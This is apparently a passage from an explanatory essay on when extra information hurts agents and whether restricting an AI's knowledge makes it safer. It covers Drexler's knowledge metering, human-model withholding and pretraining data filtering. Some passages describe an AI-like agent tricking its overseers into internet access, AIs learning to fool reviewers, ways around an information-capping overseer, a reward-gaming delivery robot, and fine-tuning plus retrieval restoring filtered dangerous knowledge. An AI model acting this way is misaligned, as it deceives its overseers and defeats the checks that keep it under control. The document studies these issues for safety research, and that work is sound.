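More information doesn't always help an agent. In *imitation learning*, an agent learns to do what an expert did in the same situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car that learns to drive from camera images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The car learns to brake when the light is on, while a car that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

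Training rewards this mistake because copying the light almost always matches what the driver did. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, the driver brakes for three seconds in every minute, and the light lags one picture behind the pedal. A car that copies the light disagrees with the driver on only two of every 600 pictures, once when the driver starts to brake and once when they stop, so it is 99.7% accurate on the recordings. When the car drives itself, however, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

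The car has the wrong model of what causes its observations. In the recordings, a hazard makes the driver brake and keep braking, so the light and the braking occur together. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard as a hidden common cause of both. When the car drives itself, a hazard no longer turns on the light.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the agent observed. In the games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. Agents with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match agents without it or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but scored lower when they played.

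In earlier tests in a realistic driving simulator, cars given a record of their own past positions predicted the expert's driving better than cars without one, but they needed an average of 2.94 interventions instead of 1.30 and had 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38. Collision counts varied widely.

Hiding the extra input is one remedy, but it removes any useful information the input contains. De Haan and colleagues instead train a policy that works with any subset of the inputs, then find the right subset by letting the agent act or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. For example, if someone switched the brake light on by hand, the expert wouldn't react, which would show that the light doesn't cause braking.

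Not everyone accepts this diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that an earlier paper attributed such failures to the agent's own actions, which lead it into situations unlike those in its training data. It describes the problem as unsolved under either explanation, because nobody has shown that a remedy for one case works for another. In the robot system it studies, copying one of the inputs solves the imitation task exactly, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

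### When others know what you know

Good's theorem also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because of what the agent knows. If others do, even a perfect reasoner can be worse off for learning something.

Suppose Ann wants to sell a used tea robot to Ben. Its battery is equally likely to be good or worn out. With a good battery, the robot is worth 80 to Ann and 100 to Ben. With a worn one, it is worth 20 to Ann and 40 to Ben. They trade only if both agree, and the price is halfway between the robot's value to Ann and its value to Ben, given what Ben can infer.

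| What Ann knows | What happens | Ann's average gain | Ben's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the battery, as Ben is aware | She sells the robot for 60 | 10 | 10 |
| The battery's condition, as Ben is aware | She sells it for 30 if the battery is worn | 5 | 5 |
| The battery's condition, but Ben thinks she doesn't | She sells it for 60 if the battery is worn | 20 | −10 |

If neither of them knows the battery's condition, the robot is worth 50 to Ann and 70 to Ben on average, so they trade at 60. If Ben knows that Ann has tested the battery, he won't pay 60, because at that price she would sell him the robot only if the battery was worn. No other price works for a robot with a good battery, because Ann would want at least 80 and Ben would pay at most 70 without knowing the battery's condition. They can trade only when the battery is worn, and Ann's average gain falls by half.

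Ann can't avoid this by ignoring the test result, because Ben can't check that she is ignoring it. She does better if she has no battery tester and Ben can see that she has none. The last row shows that the test result itself is valuable to her, and she loses only because Ben knows she has it.

Information that everyone receives can also make everyone worse off. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that it can make insurance impossible. Suppose a flood will hit exactly one of two farms, each equally likely. The dry farm will earn 100 and the flooded one 36. Both farmers dislike risk, which we can represent by valuing an income at its square root. Without insurance, each farmer expects a value of (10 + 6)/2 = 8, which is as good as a certain income of 64. If they agree to share their earnings equally, each is certain to receive 68.

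Now suppose a free public forecast reveals which farm the flood will hit. If it comes out before the farmers sign the agreement, the lucky one will refuse to sign. Without knowing which farm will be hit, each farmer would therefore give up as much as 4 to stop the forecast. If it comes out after they sign, it does no harm, and it could help if it gave the unlucky farmer time to save some of the crop.

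### Agents that would rather not find out

An agent can have a similar conflict with itself. Suppose someone will be offered dessert tomorrow. Eating it gives immediate pleasure worth 10 and causes later harm that is equally likely to be 16 or 32. This person always gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. Today, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so they get the same weight, and the dessert is a bad idea whether the harm is 16 or 32. Tomorrow, the pleasure will get full weight and the harm only half.

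If the person doesn't find out how harmful the dessert is, tomorrow they will expect a harm of 24, count it as 12, and refuse. If they find out that the harm is 16, they will count it as 8 and eat the dessert, which is a net loss of 6 by today's standards. If they find out that it is 32, they will refuse, as they would have done anyway. So, judged from today, finding out can only make the person worse off.

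*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) analyses an agent of this kind that can learn about the harm for free but can't bind its later self. The agent may choose to stop learning before it knows everything. Whenever it does so in equilibrium, its present and future selves are all better off than if it had learned everything.

People sometimes avoid information for worse reasons. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* found that 58% of participants in an experiment with restaurant-style meals ignored free calorie information. Ignoring it led the participants most at risk to eat significantly more. They seem to have used ignorance as an excuse to indulge.

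An unusual attitude to risk can have the same effect. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that looking for more evidence before a decision is sometimes not rational, because the risk of being misled can outweigh the possible gain.

For example, suppose an agent follows a rule of the kind Buchak defends elsewhere, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. A bet that wins or loses 100 with equal probability is then worth −100 + 0.5² × 200 = −50, so the agent refuses it and gets 0.

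Now someone offers a free test that predicts the result correctly 80% of the time. After a favourable prediction, the bet is worth −100 + 0.8² × 200 = 28, so the agent would take it. Before the test, the agent therefore expects to win 100 with probability 0.4, lose 100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise refuse the bet. By the agent's rule, this prospect is worth

$$-100 + 0.9^2\times 100 + 0.4^2\times 100 = -3.$$

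That is less than 0, so the agent declines the test. An agent that maximized its average winnings would value the test at 30. The agent could plan to take the test and refuse the bet whatever the prediction, but it knows it wouldn't keep to this plan after a favourable prediction. Some readers will take the example as a reason to decline evidence, and others as a reason not to weigh risk this way.

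### Would a better agent still lose?

More computing power wouldn't persuade the lucky farmer to share, stop the diner from eating the dessert, or help Ann sell a good robot. In these cases the information does harm because of what other people do or what the agent itself will want. Commitments can help. The farmers could sign an agreement to share before the forecast, and the diner could turn down the dessert in advance.

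Distraction, small samples and causal confusion are different because a better agent could have benefited from the same information, or at least ignored it. The losses they cause should shrink as agents improve, but the evidence for this is mixed.

The evidence that knowing less helps is clearest for small samples. When Parpart and colleagues reanalysed data on house prices, the take-the-best heuristic beat regression with 20 training cases and lost to it with 100. Stronger language models may also cope better with extra information, since in the two-agent house only the weakest model completed clearly fewer tasks because of it.

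Reasoning before answering seems to protect models from meaningless text. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its loss on the worst-affected tenth of the multiple-choice questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. A little reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much steadier, though raising its reasoning effort from medium to high didn't reduce its worst losses.

Akimitsu found no such protection. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points when given the irrelevant passage, and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. This is possibly because Akimitsu's passages looked relevant, so models could end up reasoning about them. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that models reasoned longer and became less accurate as the distracting text more closely resembled the question.

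Larger models aren't reliably harder to distract. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) found that they were better at resisting misleading statements but more likely to repeat irrelevant words. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 models from four families and found that distraction increased with size. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) found that larger models could be worse at ignoring instruction-like text in reference material.

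Further training can make a model more accurate but less stable. Zhang and colleagues compared Gemma 4 12B before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Average accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the drop on the worst-affected tenth of the questions also grew, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. These measurements all predate the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026, which may be harder to distract.

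## Can limiting what an AI knows make it safer without ruining its plans?

Safety researchers sometimes want an agent to plan badly. If an agent lacks the knowledge that a harmful plan requires, the plan may fail even if the agent has the wrong goals or its user has bad intentions. It is hard to withhold that knowledge without also ruining the plans that people want the agent to make.

### Stunting

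Limiting an AI's information is one form of what Bostrom calls "stunting". *Superintelligence 13* warns that stunting could make the AI useless, and that a strong AI may still infer a great deal from very little information. The summary adds that stunting may help only temporarily, because someone less careful could build an unrestricted AI that overtakes the restricted one. Still, a restricted AI might be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation.

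Whether stunting makes an AI useless depends on how much its useful plans rely on the same knowledge as harmful ones. Leaving a fact out of its world model doesn't make its planning worse if the best plan stays the same, as with the carpet that every route crosses. The best fact to withhold is one that only harmful plans depend on, but withholding it doesn't help if the AI can work it out from what it already knows.

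### How much can an AI infer from little data?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a well-known story about this, *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, the stars start to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The pattern stops after about four million bits, or seven weeks, and further messages follow every ten years. The people who receive them have an average IQ of 140 and plenty of time. They work out the physics of the senders' universe and eventually trick the senders into giving them internet access. The senders live so much more slowly that they never suspect anything.

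The people in the story stand for a fast and capable AI, and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can infer. On average, one bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But 20 perfectly chosen bits would be enough to pick out one of a million equally likely hypotheses. He argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using data this efficiently, so limited data could still allow far better inferences than people make.

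Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, puts more weight on the limit. The paper argues against Bostrom's scenario of an AI that rapidly makes itself more intelligent. Benthall treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence and lists four ways for an AI to get better at it:

- It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
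- It can start from better prior probabilities, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without learning from data.
- It can get better data, which has no upper limit but requires interacting with the world.

An AI can't keep improving its predictions just by rewriting its own code, and Benthall recommends paying more attention to who controls data and storage.

Readers of an online post about *Don't Fear the Reaper* objected that an upper limit offers little protection if it is far above human ability. One pointed out that learning good priors is a large part of becoming intelligent. The same reader agreed that strict data limits would probably slow an AI down, but noted that an AI with internet access would have more data than it could process. Benthall also calls the paper's case "not a decisive argument".

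An essay by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examines the falling apple in detail. Two apples in a video fall at the same rate and don't visibly move towards each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each about a nanometre in ten seconds. (The essay gives about a tenth of this, which doesn't fit the masses it states.) A light breeze would move them much more. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and a cage that kept out the wind.

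More video wouldn't help much, because the 21st frame adds almost nothing to the first 20. Many other theories also fit the frames, such as that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. The essay's own pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics made without any law of universal gravitation, so nobody could correctly deduce that law from them.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky says that the AI would consider general relativity, not that it would think the theory is probably true. To build a reliable plan on the theory, the AI would also need observations that distinguish it from its rivals. Just as no processing can undo a garbling, no amount of thought can distinguish two theories that predict exactly the same observations.

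The risk in practice is that designers overlook an indirect connection. Suppose the tea robot's owners don't want it to know when the house is empty, so they hide their calendar and the signals from the front door, but the robot still receives orders for tea. If the house is empty half the time, and people at home order once an hour on average at random times, then three hours without an order raise the probability that the house is empty from 50% to 95%. The robot can't work out the owners' bank card number this way, because the orders don't depend on it.

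### Teaching an AI only what its job requires

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed building AI systems around this difference. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), "knowledge metering" means controlling what information an AI receives while it learns. MDL stands for "minimum description length". The plan has four steps:

1. Developers take an AI that can improve other AIs and have it write the smallest program that can still learn well. Stored facts take up space, so the program should contain few of them.
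2. They make copies of this nearly empty learner and teach each one a narrow subject.
3. They restore each copy to a saved version between tasks, so that it doesn't accumulate information from the tasks themselves.
4. They connect several of these specialists to solve larger problems.

A system that designs aircraft, for example, could know a lot about heat and airflow but nothing about language or politics. Drexler argues that many of the missing facts are accidents of history, so the system couldn't work them out. A learner that has never been exposed to a human language can't guess whether its users speak English or Chinese. A learner also can't derive the facts of chemistry from mathematics, because they depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron.

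Drexler concedes that it may be extremely hard to judge what an AI could infer from samples of everyday knowledge. Specialists that are safe on their own might also become dangerous when someone connects them. The plan also assumes that AI systems will be able to improve other AIs before they become dangerous themselves, so that the system doing the work in step 1 isn't trying to sabotage it.

This plan suits current language models poorly because they learn general skills and particular facts from the same huge collection of text. Developers would need another way to build a capable learner that knows almost no particular facts.

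### Leaving people out of the world model

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant suggest withholding knowledge about one subject, people. They were responding to the many safety methods in which an AI learns what people want and then tries to provide it. Their main worry is that such an AI also learns what people will approve of, which isn't always what they want.

Suppose an AI designs public transport systems for new cities, and human reviewers check the designs. Half of the designs are good, and the reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, its bad designs have obvious flaws and only 10% of them pass, so 90% of approved designs are good. If the AI has learned what impresses reviewers, perhaps 90% of its bad designs pass too. Then only 50% of approved designs are good, the same as without any review.

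Kumar and Garrabrant compare an AI that models the people judging its designs to a student who practises on past exams instead of studying the material. The student's score goes up, but it becomes a worse measure of what they know. Leaving people out of the AI's world model keeps their judgment of its designs independent of how it produced them. This doesn't solve the problem entirely, because developers who keep fixing an AI until its designs look right may still end up with one that fools them.

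Keeping an AI ignorant about people could also limit the damage from software bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's objective, an AI designed to solve puzzles will do badly at them, while one that accurately represents human values may pursue the opposite of what people want. A good psychological model would also help an AI manipulate its operators or find loopholes they will overlook.

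Kumar and Garrabrant give a frank account of the difficulties:

- It is hard to tell an AI what to do without relying on its understanding of people. A written objective usually leaves out something that people care about.
- Most useful tasks contain information about people. A transport system has to suit its passengers, and even an abstract puzzle says something about whoever set it.
- An AI without a model of people may perform worse than one that has it, so developers who leave it out could fall behind.
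- Even a superb theorem prover or manufacturing system doesn't by itself give people a good future. Someone still has to decide how to use it.

They don't regard their arguments as decisive. They think developers should model people either very well or not at all, and should decide which early. Developers of language models have in effect chosen to model people, since these systems learn from human writing.

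### Capping what an agent works out about people

A more precise scheme lets an agent think about anything, as long as it doesn't learn much about a particular person by doing so. For example, a reviewer in a closed room might approve or reject an agent's plans for curing cancer. The developers want the agent to find a real cure without learning how to trick the reviewer into accepting a useless one.

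Withholding data about the reviewer isn't enough, because a powerful agent could work out a lot by reasoning. The scheme therefore restricts *logical information*, which is what an agent learns from the results of calculations rather than from observing the world. It works as follows:

1. The agent asks a second program, the overseer, for permission to run a calculation.
2. The overseer estimates how much the result would improve its own predictions of the reviewer's answers.
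3. If the improvement would be too large, the overseer refuses. Otherwise it runs the calculation and adds the result to a store that the agent can read.
4. The agent uses the store to write its plan.

The argument for safety assumes that the overseer is at least as good at prediction as the agent. If the agent could use the store to predict the reviewer well, the overseer could too. The overseer keeps the store too small for its own predictions to be good, so the agent's predictions must also be poor.

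This argument has several flaws. An approved calculation could itself contain a superintelligent program, which might manipulate the agent or search for results that the overseer will wrongly consider harmless. The agent also learns from each refusal that the forbidden calculation would have revealed something about the reviewer. And an overseer that can already predict the reviewer perfectly would approve everything, because no calculation could teach it more about the reviewer.

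The store can also become less safe as it grows. The overseer needs more time to read a larger store, and an overseer with more time can draw more conclusions. Old results that once revealed nothing about the reviewer may then reveal a lot.

The cap may also protect the wrong information, because counting bits is as poor a guide to safety as it was to planning. Suppose the reviewer is equally likely to approve or reject a plan, and gives one of 1,024 equally likely reasons for each rejection. The total uncertainty about the answer is six bits. The decision accounts for one, and the reason accounts for an average of five, since it takes ten bits but is needed only half the time. An agent that learns only the decision still lacks five of the six bits, but it knows exactly which plans will pass.

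Tightening the cap on what the agent may learn about people would make it useless. A better method for solving equations might help the agent cure cancer but also help it predict people, so the overseer would have to forbid the method. More fundamentally, finding a plan that helps people means learning something about what they want. If the agent may learn nothing about which plans the reviewer would accept, it can't search for a good one.

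Even a perfect limit on what an agent knows about people wouldn't rule out harm, because the agent could destroy something they need without predicting how they will react.

### Filtering what language models read

Developers of language models can more practically remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as one form of *capability control*, meaning hard limits on what a model can do. They argue that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment. Aligned behaviour depends on context, which people can exploit by, for example, presenting a dangerous request as a lesson. Instructions for making a virus more lethal, however, should be unavailable in every context.

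Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. A model that has learned to refuse questions about weapons still has the knowledge, and a clever prompt or a little further training may bring it out. Filtering is meant to keep the model from ever acquiring that knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models of 6.9 billion parameters from learning information related to biological weapons by filtering their training data. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, between 8% and 9% of the total. They then trained models from scratch on the remaining documents.

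In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a small language model to score how harmful each document was. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while keeping knowledge of biology intact.

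| Study | Removed subject | Effect on that subject | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological threats | Fell to chance when the model had to judge each answer separately | No loss observed outside biology |
| Chen and colleagues | Several kinds of weapon | Fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25% | No significant loss |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Fell to about chance on two medical exams | Slightly worse in biology, unchanged elsewhere |

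The fall in Chen and colleagues' experiment removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It looks small because the unfiltered model didn't score far above guessing. Their results also show how hard it is to choose a filter. The classifier that did best on a set of AI-written test documents was no help on real training data. Adding it as a second check produced a model that did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on everything.

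Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the standard test of biological threats, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested their models without showing the options side by side.

Rathi and Radford's largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. The best filtered one predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, with an equivalent figure of about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, but even the largest were far smaller than current commercial systems.

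Companies already filter some training data. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous knowledge about biosecurity out of the training data for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that companies reveal very little about such work, so outsiders can't easily tell how well it works.

All three experiments measured what models know or how well they predict text, not how well they plan. They give good evidence that filtering can remove knowledge of one subject while leaving knowledge of most others intact, but they don't show how much this would hinder an agent pursuing a long plan.

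### When the missing facts come back

An agent doesn't have to remember a fact if it can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a short passage that contained the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and use facts they did not have in memory.

Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and it stopped the models from using the passages. But someone who can download a model can also train it further. No combination of safeguards held up when a model was both trained further on the dangerous subject and given a passage containing the answer.

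Training alone was much less effective against filtering. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. Defenders of filtering can fairly argue that this makes misuse harder. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a person who can give a model the right document already has it, so the model adds little. That argument is less reassuring for an agent that does its own searches and combines what it finds.

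An agent might also piece together missing facts from those it still has. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model could recover a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts. The filtering experiments mostly tested whether models could recall or look up facts, so they provide little evidence about how easily a strong model could do this. As an example of how little a model may need, Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which picked up some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents with only an occasional French phrase.

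An AI's chance of working out a withheld fact presumably depends on the kind of fact. A strong reasoner might reconstruct a step that follows from general chemistry, but it would have more trouble with one found only by trying many possibilities in a laboratory, like Drexler's examples of facts that nobody can derive from first principles. Access to a laboratory would remove much of that protection.

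O'Brien and colleagues think the ability to use supplied facts could also help, because a company could train a model without dangerous knowledge and give trusted users a database containing that knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put the knowledge in separate parts of the model, which the developer can switch on or off. One such model behaved much like several separate models, each trained without a different subject. This held at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and isn't sure it will ever use the method in its products.

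### Better plans by whose standards?

Good's theorem guarantees that free information never makes an ideal agent's plans worse by the agent's own standards, but those plans may not get better for anyone else.

Suppose the tea robot earns 10 points for each delivery the customer signs for and loses 1 point per minute. Making and delivering tea takes five minutes, while bringing an empty cup takes one. Customers sign without looking when they are on the phone, which is 30% of the time. Otherwise, they refuse to sign for an empty cup.

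| What the robot knows | What it does | Its average reward | Customers who get tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not whether the customer is on the phone | Always makes tea | 5.0 | 100% |
| Whether the customer is on the phone | Brings an empty cup during calls | 6.2 | 70% |

The information is worth 1.2 per delivery to the robot, but customers lose 30% of their tea when the robot has it. Hiding it therefore improves the plan by the customers' standards, even though the plan becomes worse by the robot's own.

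A robot that wants what its customers want would use the same information to leave the tea quietly beside anyone on the phone. If its owners hide the calls from it, it will interrupt those customers. The restriction that stops a dishonest robot from cheating therefore makes an honest one clumsy, and owners who don't know which kind they have can't tell which effect they will get.

Ignorance can also cause accidents whatever the agent's goals are, as with the self-driving car that splashes pedestrians or the robot that has no information about slippery floors. Similarly, a language model may still answer questions about a subject that has been removed from it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models sometimes gave fluent but false medical answers, such as that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer.

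Limiting what an agent knows may harm its planning less if the agent can recognise what it doesn't know, as the robot did when it slowed down because the floor might be slippery. Rathi and Radford found something similar when they trained models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model that had seen a placeholder instead of each medical word refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. They suggest that a model can easily tell a subject it has studied from one it hasn't.

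This worked less well when the filter had removed whole documents. Those models refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so developers couldn't easily make them treat dangerous and harmless parts of a missing subject differently. Telling an agent exactly what it is missing may also help it find those facts, just as the overseer's refusals showed the agent which calculations would be revealing.

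Defenders of restriction can point out that one gap in an agent's knowledge may be enough to spoil a complicated plan. If a harmful plan has ten steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole plan works 60% of the time. If missing knowledge reduces one step's chance to 20%, the plan's chance falls to 13%. Developers would only need to withhold something that the agent needs and can't replace.

Sceptics can reply that missing knowledge disrupts useful plans just as easily. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the virology needed to create a pathogen is also essential for developing vaccines. An AI that does medical research needs that knowledge, though one that only schedules trains doesn't. Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that this trade-off gets harder to avoid as systems become more general. Targeted ignorance is therefore easier to reconcile with usefulness in Drexler's narrow specialists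 than in an assistant meant to help with anything.

Some critics argue that knowledge in large models is so interconnected that nobody can remove the dangerous part without damaging general reasoning. The filtering experiments are evidence against the strongest version of this objection, at least for small models and tests of factual knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that removal doesn't have to be perfect, because making a dangerous capability harder to recover already stops most people who would misuse it. That reply is more convincing about people with little time and money than about a capable agent that can search, run experiments and keep trying with little effort.
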